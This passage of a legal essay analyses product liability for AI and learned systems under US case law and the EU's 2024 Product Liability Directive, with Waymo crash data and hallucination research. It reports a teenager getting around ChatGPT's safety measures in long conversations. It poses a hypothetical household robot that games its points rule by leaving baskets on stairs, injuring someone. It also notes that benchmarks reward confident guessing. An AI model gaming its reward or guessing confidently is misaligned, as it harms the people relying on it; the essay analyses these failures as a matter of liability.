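The claims in *Raine* depend more heavily on training. Adam Raine used a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update to that model because it flattered users. When the suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weakened. In its answer to the complaint, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safety measures.

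If the Raines can show that GPT-4o's safety training weakened over long conversations, they can propose an alternative design without training a better model. They can argue that OpenAI should have ended the conversation or brought in a person once its systems detected a risk of suicide. As in *Benavides*, the claim is that the product lacked a safeguard against a weakness left by training. OpenAI's misuse defense would then matter less if the company could have foreseen that a distressed teenager would try to get around the rules.

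The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle part of the dispute by defining AI systems as products. This would make it easier for people like Garcia to get into court, but to prove a design defect they would still have to show that the company could have used a reasonable alternative design that was safer.

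## The defect test in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and lists software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The US Congress is still considering whether to define AI systems as products. Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't divide defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. A court can therefore consider how safe the product should have been without first deciding which kind of defect a learned error resembles.

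### Which countries are ready

The directive covers products that companies put on the EU market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier ones. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from about August, a recent correction moved the start date one day earlier. The correction didn't change the rules on AI.

Each member state must pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and many are late. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by August, and twelve other countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

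An injured person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Someone hurt by software in a country that is late in implementing it may have to sue under the older law, which is less clear about whether software is a product.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect", or less safe than EU or national law requires. The court considers what the general public is entitled to expect, not what the injured person expected. If a car with automatic braking drives into a farmer's hay wagon in broad daylight, the farmer would argue that the public is entitled to expect the car to stop. The maker could reply that everyone knows cameras make mistakes. But people can be entitled to more safety than experience has taught them to expect, and European courts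 have already applied the "entitled to expect" standard to products with a known failure rate.

Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists nine of them, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and the effects of other products connected to it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine's user losing concentration, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Both points would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, who blamed Tesla for relying on an inattentive driver. Courts must also consider whether a product whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. An automatic emergency brake seems to be such a product.

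The farmer doesn't formally have to propose a reasonable alternative design, but the issue may still arise in practice. *Product Liability in the Age of AI* argues that courts can often judge a defect only by weighing the costs and benefits of extra safety measures, and that they will struggle to do this for a measure such as using different training data. Under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, even if the better one is an updated version of the same product. A retrained network that stops for wagons would therefore be useful evidence for the farmer, but it wouldn't prove a defect by itself.

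A product is also defective if it lacks the safety required by law. The law firm Freshfields expects this to include the parts of the AI Act that directly affect an AI product's technical safety. The Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so they will probably add little to the defect test at first.

The directive is inconsistent about what a breach of safety law proves. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Gerhard Wagner (2026), a law professor in Berlin, points out that Article 7 treats such a breach as a defect, whereas Article 10 treats it only as grounds for a presumption of defect, which the maker can rebut. He concludes that the EU's Court of Justice will have to resolve the contradiction.

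### Does the rule on learning reach a frozen model?

Courts must also consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after a product goes on sale. Under Recital 32, people can legitimately expect makers to design software and algorithms that prevent hazardous behaviour, so a maker that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

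A product can surprise its maker because it changes after sale or because nobody noticed a rule it already followed. A robot vacuum cleaner might keep adjusting its weights in its owner's home, so that two units that were identical when sold behave differently after a year in different homes. An investigator could then compare a failed unit with a sound one again. New learning can also erase old learning, so the cleaner might learn to handle a new carpet but lose its ability to stop at the stairs. The camera network that missed the hay wagon has frozen weights, so it applied the same rule on the day of the crash as on the day of sale, but nobody had noticed what the rule was.

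*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, stresses that frozen systems are also unpredictable, because their training data may represent the world badly or they may fit that data too closely. The researchers doubt that safety rules will allow continuous learning where it could cause physical harm, and they report a preliminary consensus against it in vehicle regulation. If they are right, frozen systems will cause most of the injuries, so it matters whether recital 32 covers those systems.

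Izquierdo Grau (2026) argues that the learning factor should apply to generative AI and not to systems whose behaviour stays the same after deployment. This distinction is awkward because most language models also run on weights that stay fixed between updates, although some store notes about their users and so respond differently over time.

The wording mostly supports limiting the factor to products that change after sale. Article 7 refers to learning after sale, and the recital's sentence about unexpected behaviour begins with "Consequently", which ties it to the same idea. The farmer could answer that a frozen network also developed its behaviour, only earlier, and that people expect safe design from all software. This argument is reasonable, but recitals guide the interpretation of a directive and can't extend an article by themselves.

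The farmer loses little if the argument fails, because Article 7 covers the safety of any product, and relying on windows and tail lights is one of this network's characteristics. The weakness was also there when the maker sold the car, so the maker can't claim that it arose later. The maker of the vacuum cleaner could make that claim. Recital 32 is most useful here because it allows the owner to reply that selling a cleaner that can learn without limits was a design choice.

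The maker still isn't liable for all unexpected behaviour that causes harm, because the directive provides compensation only for damage caused by a defective product. But under the recital, the maker can't avoid liability just because nobody intended or foresaw the behaviour.

### "Obvious malfunction" and other aids to proof

The directive's definition of a defect doesn't use the word "malfunction". The word appears only in connection with proof, and the directive doesn't define it. If a claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances, the court must presume that the product was defective. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

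Anyone can see that an exploding bottle has malfunctioned without knowing why, and the same is true of some trained behaviour. If a robot lawnmower drives through a greenhouse, the owner shouldn't have to find out whether a sensor broke or a network misclassified glass as open air. Requiring a departure from the specification, as a maker might argue for, would make the presumption of defect useless to people who can't see inside the product. It is harder to tell whether a diagnostic program has malfunctioned when it misses a tumour, because even a good program misses some.

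The directive provides several other presumptions:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Example with a learned product |
|---|---|---|
| The maker didn't disclose evidence as required | A defect | It withholds its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | It lacks a safeguard that the law requires |
| The product had a defect that typically causes this kind of harm | The causal link | A car that ignores trailers hits one |
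| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Nobody can explain why the network chose its output |

The last of these was written with products like neural networks in mind. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Its examples of causal links that are hard to prove include those that depend on the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they create the difficulty.

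The claimant still has to show that a defect is likely. Suppose a national court normally requires about 90 per cent certainty, and the farmer's evidence makes a defect 65 per cent likely. The farmer would ordinarily lose but could win with the presumption. The presumption would help much less in countries such as Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

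Claimants can ask for evidence before arguing that their case is too difficult to prove. Once they have presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. For a neural network, this could include the training data, labels, test results and logs. The court can also require the maker to compile the material and present it in an understandable form. It probably can't make a company train a second network so that an expert can compare the two.

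Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that disclosure won't always be enough, since even a cooperative maker may be unable to explain its system's decisions. Their argument supports the presumption for difficult cases.

### Defects that arise after the sale

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. This makes sense for a kettle that the owner has damaged. But the defence doesn't apply to a defect that results from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. A maker has that control as long as it can send updates itself or through another company. Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms.

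For most connected products, then, the maker can't avoid liability by arguing that the product learned its dangerous behaviour later. A maker that permanently gave up the ability to send updates might have a better defence against later defects, but it couldn't correct its mistakes.

A large enough change can turn an old product into a new one in law. The directive calls this a substantial modification and defines it mainly by reference to product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it meets both of these conditions:

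- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Under Recital 40, an update or continuous learning can substantially modify a product, which then counts as new from the moment of the change. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on sale, but a substantial modification restarts that period. If a company sells a robot in January 2027 and substantially modifies it in June 2030, the period runs until June 2040 instead of January 2037. A robot sold in 2025 might also come under the new rules after such a modification, though the directive isn't clear about this.

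These rules work better for updates than for learning. An update has a date and a version number, but a robot that changes slightly every day may pass the legal threshold without anyone knowing when. The foresight condition is also odd, because a maker that writes "may learn new tasks" in its risk assessment could argue that it foresaw almost any change. That statement would then be evidence against the maker if it failed to guard against the danger.

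If another company substantially modifies a product without the original maker's consent and then supplies it, that company becomes its manufacturer. This could apply to a firm that retrains someone else's model for a new purpose.

### Undiscoverable or merely untested?

A maker can also escape liability under the development-risk defence by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the maker itself knew.

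In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission suggested that the defence shouldn't apply to products that keep learning. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that this was partly because a victim would find it very hard to show that the problem already existed when the product left its maker. Izquierdo Grau notes in *Development risks defence in the digital age* that the Commission's 2022 proposal nevertheless kept the defence. The final directive keeps it too.

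Wagner thinks keeping the defence is right and does little harm. Courts already judge a design by the safety technology available at the relevant time, so a product isn't defective just because engineers later find a safer method. Makers therefore need the defence in few cases. In forty years, he writes, no German maker is known to have used it successfully. That record is reassuring about medicines and machines, but it is weak evidence about learned behaviour, which few courts have had to consider.

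Other scholars would go further than Wagner and free makers from liability for errors that come from a product's own learning rather than from a mistake in its design, manufacture or instructions. But letting the product learn was part of the design.

Whether the defence can succeed depends largely on what a court takes the defect to be. If it is the network's general tendency to learn bad rules, the defence should always fail, because researchers have known about that tendency for years. If it is one particular bad rule, such as ignoring vehicles without tail lights, the maker can at least argue that nobody could have found it.

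With frozen weights, that argument is usually weak. Anyone with the network can show it a picture of a hay wagon and see what happens, so the error was discoverable even if nobody looked. But a maker can't test everything. Suppose a scene varies in 30 ways, each with two options, such as wet or dry road. That gives

2³⁰ = about 1.07 billion scenes

A scene with 30 details that can each be present or absent has about a billion versions. A thousand computers that each simulate one version a second would finish in about 12 days, but with 40 such details they would need almost 35 years. If a court treated every possible test as accessible knowledge, makers of frozen models could never use the development-risk defence, whereas counting only the tests makers usually run would reward them for testing little. A sensible middle course would be to ask whether known methods, such as testing on rare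 objects or editing suspicious cues, would have found the error.

The maker of a product that keeps learning has a better argument, because the weights that caused the harm didn't exist when the maker tested the product. But the maker could still have tested how the product learns, or set limits that learning couldn't change. Recital 32 also counts against the maker, but the defence is in an article, which takes precedence over a recital.

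The directive refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or during the period" in which the maker had control, but doesn't settle which date applies. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), uses the date when the product left the maker's control. A maker that is still sending updates presumably has to keep up with new discoveries. The first person hurt by an unknown fault might then lose their claim, while someone hurt after researchers had described the fault would win.

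National law can also change the result. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether. Wagner writes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has refused it for manufacturing defects, so the old categories could return there. A German court might allow the defence to the maker who collected too few pictures but deny it to the maker whose script scrambled the hay wagon labels, if it treated that mistake as a manufacturing defect.

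### A robot that left the laundry on the stairs

Suppose Marta, who lives in Munich, buys a household robot in March 2027. It carries laundry upstairs to places that she has marked. In September 2028 the maker sends an update that lets the robot choose its own drop-off points and learn from experience. It gets 10 points for each basket it delivers upstairs and loses one point for every 10 seconds it takes:

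Leaving the basket in the bedroom: 10 − 7 = 3

Leaving it on the top step: 10 − 4 = 6

The robot tries both and settles on the top step. In November, Marta's father trips over a basket there and breaks his hip.

A person injured by something a household robot left on a staircase can sue even if they didn't buy the robot. They would argue that the public is entitled to expect a household robot not to leave things on a staircase, and that its ability to keep learning made strict limits more important. An instruction in the manual telling owners to check the stairs doesn't make the robot safe.

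The maker might say that Marta left the basket there herself. Her father shows the court photographs and the robot's app history, which make his claim plausible, and asks for the logs, the scoring rule and the test records. If the maker fails to hand them over as required, the court must presume a defect. Suppose the maker complies, and the logs show that the robot left the basket on the top step after 14 of the last 15 washes but never before the update.

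The father could now call this an obvious malfunction. The maker would answer that the robot did exactly what earned it the most points, but that explains the behaviour without making it any less obviously wrong to someone using the stairs. If the court doesn't find the malfunction obvious, he can argue that a defect is likely and that he can't reasonably prove how the robot's learning produced the habit. But since he has the scoring rule, he may not need a presumption of defect. Once he has established the defect, the court should readily presume that it caused the fall, because a basket left on the stairs typically causes falls.

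The maker's first defence, that the robot didn't have this habit when it went on sale, is true but doesn't help, because the habit came from an update the maker sent. The update may also be a substantial modification if the original risk assessment didn't cover a robot choosing where to leave things.

The maker then raises the development-risk defence, saying that no robot in its tests behaved this way and that the behaviour appears only in homes with a narrow landing. The father's expert repeats the calculation above and points out that developers have known since at least 2016 that software can earn points in ways they didn't want. A test in a house with stairs would have revealed the problem, and a penalty of 20 points for blocking them would have prevented it. On these facts, the maker could have discovered the danger by testing for it, so the father should win.

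The case would be harder if the scoring rule had been sound and the robot had learned the habit by treating the family's praise of their dog as praise for itself. Noticing this might have taken months in a home with a dog, and the maker could plausibly say that no one could have discovered that particular habit. The father would answer that a fixed rule against leaving objects on stairs would have prevented the fall however the robot had learned the habit, and that the lack of such a rule was the defect.

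If the maker had instead trained the new behaviour in its laboratory and released it as an update with frozen weights, every updated robot would have it. An expert could then reproduce the behaviour on a mock staircase, and the father wouldn't need to rely on the factor on learning.

After the accident, the maker might send another update that keeps the robot's baskets off the stairs, and a regulator might order a recall. The court should take a recall into account, but neither the update nor the recall proves by itself that the earlier version was defective. This rule removes one reason for makers to delay safety updates. The court could reduce the father's compensation if he had seen the basket and carelessly tried to step over it.

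### Losses that the directive doesn't cover

The father can claim for his injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for pain and suffering if German law allows it. He can also claim for damaged property and lost personal data, but not for the robot itself or anything used only for work. Wagner finds this last exclusion absurd, since after a crash the owner of a private car could claim for damage to the vehicle under these rules but the owner of a delivery van could not. The farmer could likewise claim for a broken leg but not for the hay wagon.

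Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't count as damage by themselves, though other laws may provide compensation. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) under its own brand is liable if a defect injures someone, but not if the agent merely loses the customer's money.

Advice from chatbots may also fall outside the directive. Under recital 13, information is not a product. Wagner concludes that product liability doesn't apply if a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice and someone falls ill. He supports the exclusion because the defect test is badly suited to balancing free expression against other rights. But the same recital treats AI systems as products and notes that software can cause damage "through its execution". Unlike an e-book, a chatbot composes its answer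 by running, so the Court of Justice could disagree with him. Judge Conway faced much the same problem in *Garcia*.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with some of the remaining cases. It would have given people suing under national fault-based law presumptions about causation and better access to evidence, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules for AI, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act doesn't itself give injured people a right to compensation.

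## When an expected error counts as a defect

Courts in Europe and the United States don't require products to be perfectly safe, which makes it hard to judge whether a product is defective when its maker knows it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a program that reads medical scans gives a wrong answer in 1 per cent of cases, and its label says so. If hospitals use it on a million scans a year, it will give about 10,000 wrong answers, and some of them will harm patients. Each is an expected error, meaning a wrong output within the system's known error rate. The program still meets its specification, so an injured patient has to argue that it is defective by some other standard.

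### One crash, the whole fleet or one kind of turn

Suppose an automated fleet has 20 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. In 15 of the 20, a car turns right across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist.

| Situation | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Turning right across a cycle lane | 3 | 15 |
| Everything else | 97 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

A court or regulator could judge each crash separately and find a defect whenever the car's driving caused it. Every driving system would then be defective, however safe, because all of them crash eventually. The injured person is still likely to see it this way, because a car shouldn't hit a cyclist.

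If we judge the fleet by its overall crash rate instead, it isn't defective, because it has 80 fewer crashes than human drivers would. But the benefits go mostly to different people from those harmed. Twelve more cyclists are hurt on right turns, while there are 92 fewer crashes of other kinds. A cyclist could fairly object that making motorists safer elsewhere doesn't justify a car that is five times as likely as a human driver to hit her.

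The remaining option is to judge the rate within each kind of situation. The fleet would then be defective in how it turns across cycle lanes and sound in everything else. The maker could keep the cars on the road and plan routes that avoid these turns until it had better software. If the new software only matched human drivers on these turns, the total would fall from 20 crashes to 8.

### Could the cluster be chance?

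Crashes are rare and irregular, so a fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers at these turns wouldn't have exactly three crashes every time. If the expected number is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of k crashes:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

With λ = 3, the chance of six or more crashes is about 8 per cent, so six would be weak evidence of a problem. The chance of 15 or more is about one in 1.5 million.

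That calculation treats the human figure of 3 as exact. If it is only a count of human crashes over the same mileage, it could easily have been 1 or 6. Allowing for that, 18 crashes would split at least 15 to 3 against the fleet about one time in 265 if the fleet and human drivers were equally safe, which is still strong evidence, though much weaker.

Analysts who search for clusters will also find some that are due to chance. If they check 100 kinds of situation, each with three expected crashes, about three will have seven or more by luck alone. Fifteen crashes in one of them would still be very unlikely by chance. But an analyst who defines the situation after seeing the crashes can always make the system look bad. For example, human drivers probably had no crashes with a cyclist in a red helmet on a wet Tuesday, so a single one would make the system look worse than they are. When situations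 are that narrow, judging by situation is the same as judging each crash separately. Analysts can avoid this by choosing the categories beforehand or by testing a suspected cluster on later crashes.

### Infected blood

European courts had to deal with known failure rates long before neural networks. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), 114 people sued in England's High Court after catching hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but when most of the claimants caught it, nobody could have kept it out, because scientists either hadn't yet discovered the virus or had no test for it. The virus came from the donors, not from outside contamination, according to the text of the judgment in Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*.

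The blood authorities argued that the public could expect only that they had taken all reasonable precautions. Mr Justice Burton held instead that the public was entitled to expect blood free from infection. He called the infected bags "non-standard" because they differed from what the producer meant to supply. He considered it irrelevant whether anyone could have avoided the risk. Doctors' knowledge of the risk didn't change what the public could expect, because nobody had warned the patients. The development-risk defence also failed, because once the general risk was known, the authorities couldn't rely on being unable to detect the infection in a particular bag.

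The idea of a non-standard unit fits learned errors poorly because every car in the fleet has the same weights, which is also why these errors are hard to treat as manufacturing defects. Burton's reasoning would fit a corrupted copy of the software.

His treatment of public knowledge applies better to learned systems. If radiologists know that a program misses one cancer in 100 and patients don't, the radiologists' knowledge doesn't lower what patients are entitled to expect. A maker that has published an error rate can hardly say that nobody could have discovered that the program makes errors.

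### Pacemakers with a raised risk

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from groups in which only some devices had a fault. The pacemakers were 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as normal ones, and the maker recommended replacing them. Doctors couldn't tell whether an implanted device had the fault. The court had to decide whether patients who had a device surgically removed needed to prove that it had the fault.

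The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a product from such a group may count as defective without proof that it has the fault. It relied on the devices' "abnormal potential for damage", as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The maker also had to pay for a replacement where one was needed to restore the expected level of safety, the court announced (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015). Suppose one in 10,000 normal pacemakers fails, compared with 20 in 10,000 from the affected group. The ruling also covers the 9,980 in that group that would have worked.

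A raised risk can be a defect before anything has failed, and that principle suits software. When every car in a fleet runs an identical copy of the same frozen weights, it is easy to show that one car shares the fleet's risk. The ruling could help more with household robots that keep learning, since nobody may know which of them have learned a dangerous behaviour.

It is uncertain how far the court's ruling extends. The barrister Lawrence West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads it as limited to products with unusual functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. On that reading, an automated insulin pump would probably qualify and a program that recommends films would not, while a robotaxi is a less clear case. The court didn't specify what "abnormal" means, as Lonardo points out on a King's College London blog.

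### Hips that shed metal

The fullest discussion of failure rates is in the High Court's *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018). The 312 claimants had received the Pinnacle Ultamet, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved against a metal liner. They said that metal debris from the joint had damaged the surrounding tissue and that they had needed further surgery.

They argued mainly that this tendency was itself the defect. Mrs Justice Andrews rejected this because every artificial hip sheds debris and will fail if the patient lives long enough, so all of them would be defective. She criticised Burton's reasoning in the blood case as circular, because he had started from the harmful characteristic and worked back to a defect. Following *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd* (2016), a High Court case about an artificial hip, she treated safety as relative. A known risk that comes with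 normal use isn't a defect, but an abnormal level of that risk can be.

The claimants therefore had to show that this hip was materially more likely to fail within ten years than a suitable comparator. They couldn't, because patients with different hips differed in age and activity, surgeons had changed how readily they operated again, and the registry data mixed old products with new ones. They also didn't say how large a difference had to be to count as material. DePuy suggested that anything less than double shouldn't count, but Andrews declined to set a threshold. She noted that an extra 5 per cent risk of death from a drug might be unacceptable, whereas a hip with a 5 per cent failure rate might be acceptable even if another had 3 per cent.

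This is the closest of the three cases to the problem of expected errors. A court following it would excuse the scan program's ordinary misses and ask whether the program missed more than it should. An example that DePuy's lawyer used, and that Andrews accepted, suggests that a fleet shouldn't be judged by its overall rate alone, though the case seems at first to favour doing so. Suppose a drug carries a 1 per cent risk of stroke, which rises to 80 per cent if the patient also takes a second drug. The defect is that people can't safely take the two together, not the drug's general tendency to cause strokes. By the same reasoning, a driving system could be defective because it can't safely turn across a cycle lane, even if it is safe on average.

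The maker in the example knew about the 1 per cent risk but might have had no way to discover the interaction. On Andrews's approach, the defect is the abnormal part of the risk, so the maker could still use the development-risk defence. Similarly, a maker that expects some errors may not have known that some of them cluster.

Both English judgments applied the 1985 rules, which the new directive replaces in the EU, and neither binds courts in other countries. The new directive keeps the phrase both judgments interpreted, the safety that people are entitled to expect, so EU courts could adopt either approach. An error that would not be a defect under *Gee* might be one on Burton's reasoning if nobody had told the public about it.

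### Safer than whom?

How bad a failure rate looks can depend heavily on the comparator, as Andrews's choice shows. Registry data suggested that 13.98 per cent of the Ultamet hips would fail within ten years, though she thought the figure unreliable. About 5 per cent of hips fixed with bone cement failed, which would have made the Ultamet look almost three times as bad. But the Ultamet was uncemented, and surgeons gave it to younger, more active patients. She compared it with the uncemented metal-and-plastic hip that it was designed to improve on. Surgeons had expected about 15 per cent of those hips to fail.

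The fleet with 20 injury crashes has the same problem. These figures are invented:

| Comparator | Crashes over the same mileage | How the fleet looks |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | 100 | Far safer |
| Careful human driver | 40 | Safer |
| Best rival system | 15 | Slightly worse |
| The fleet's previous software | 10 | Twice as dangerous |

Comparing a driverless car with the average driver answers the public-health question of whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Negligence law holds human drivers to the standard of a reasonably careful person, so a car that only had to beat the average would face an easier test than the people it replaced. The average is also a poor guide where the law forbids something outright. Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly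 before it declared its school-bus recall, but human violations don't make it legal for a robotaxi to do the same.

A careful driver is a fairer standard, but their crash rate is much harder to measure. Police record crashes, and sometimes whether a driver was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo instead models a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. It uses the model to assess how well its system avoids collisions, but says it can't readily derive a crash rate from the model.

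Chance also affects comparisons with rivals, since a fleet as safe as the best rival would still have 20 or more crashes about 12 per cent of the time. Andrews also refused to compare the Ultamet with other new hip implants launched at about the same time, because the least improved of several good products would then be defective. She allowed comparison only with products that had been on sale long enough to have a track record. Driving software may change every few weeks, so a rival product could be out of date by the time it had one.

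If an update has introduced a fault, the most useful comparison is with the previous version. If the fleet were still as safe as before, it would have 20 or more crashes only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the new software is very probably worse, though still far safer than human drivers. Under the EU directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. That rule protects makers who improve their products, but a maker would have trouble relying on it after replacing safe software with a more dangerous version.

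### Waymo's crash figures

On its safety data page, Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, when human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the top of its 95 per cent Poisson interval, which runs from 0.6 to 8.8, is still 85 per cent below the human figure.

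An earlier peer-reviewed study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, gave similar results. According to Waymo, it covered 56.7 million miles and found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it also found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries.

The company also breaks the newer figures down by type of crash, which makes it possible to look for clusters. These are some of the injury crashes:

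| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo. Waymo did no worse than human drivers on any crash type in the table. It had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but these numbers are too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

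These categories are broad, though, so the figures are strong evidence about Waymo's overall crash rate but much weaker evidence about any particular situation. The first row would be the same if all 15 intersection crashes had happened in one kind of turn where human drivers would have had three crashes.

The human figures are partly estimates. Waymo raises the injury benchmark because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74 per cent. A stricter comparison also made little difference. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

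Other gaps matter more for finding defects. The comparison leaves out freeways. It combines every software version, so millions of earlier miles could hide the effect of a bad update. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figures include only crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in them. Waymo says the data aren't meant to establish whether its system is safe enough, which it decides separately before releasing software.

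### Why some false answers are expected

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, a different kind of expected error that researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of these errors follow from ordinary statistics, even if everything in the training text is true. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

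Their argument turns writing into a yes-or-no question. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Any statement above a certain threshold counts as "valid" and the rest as errors. A model that often confuses the two in the test will also write falsehoods of its own:

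error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. V/E is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Basic training on large amounts of text tends to keep δ small, because a model can lower its training penalty by reducing this gap.

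Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it hasn't seen from the number that appear exactly once in the training data. This is an old statistical method, due to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen at all. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from basic training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. With 100 million examples and good calibration, the full formula gives

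20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%

The same model would almost never be wrong about Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in its training data. A low overall error rate can therefore hide a high one for questions about obscure people, much as the fleet's total hid its record with cyclists.

The proof's minimum error rate applies only to models that have had just the basic training. The proof also assumes error-free training text, so real models may do worse. Some mistakes have other causes, such as a model that is too weak for the task. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials, whereas a related model that reasons step by step counted correctly.

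Earlier work by two of the same researchers had a more basic limitation, which *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, points out. The earlier work defined a fact as a statement that could appear in the source documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia didn't contain. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, but neither definition helps a court decide which false statements are dangerous.

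### Guessing is partly a choice

A finished product can still avoid stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions, do arithmetic with a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. They think hallucinations persist through later training largely because of how developers test their models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score higher than one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

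Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and has a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the others:

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score losing 9 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 790 | 210 | 0 | 790 | −1,100 |
| Answers only if at least 90% sure | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |

The model contains the same information in both rows, but its rate of confident error is 21 per cent in one and zero in the other. This makes it difficult for a company to defend the 21 per cent rate as a limit of current technology. Someone injured by a false answer could propose the more cautious model as a reasonable alternative design.

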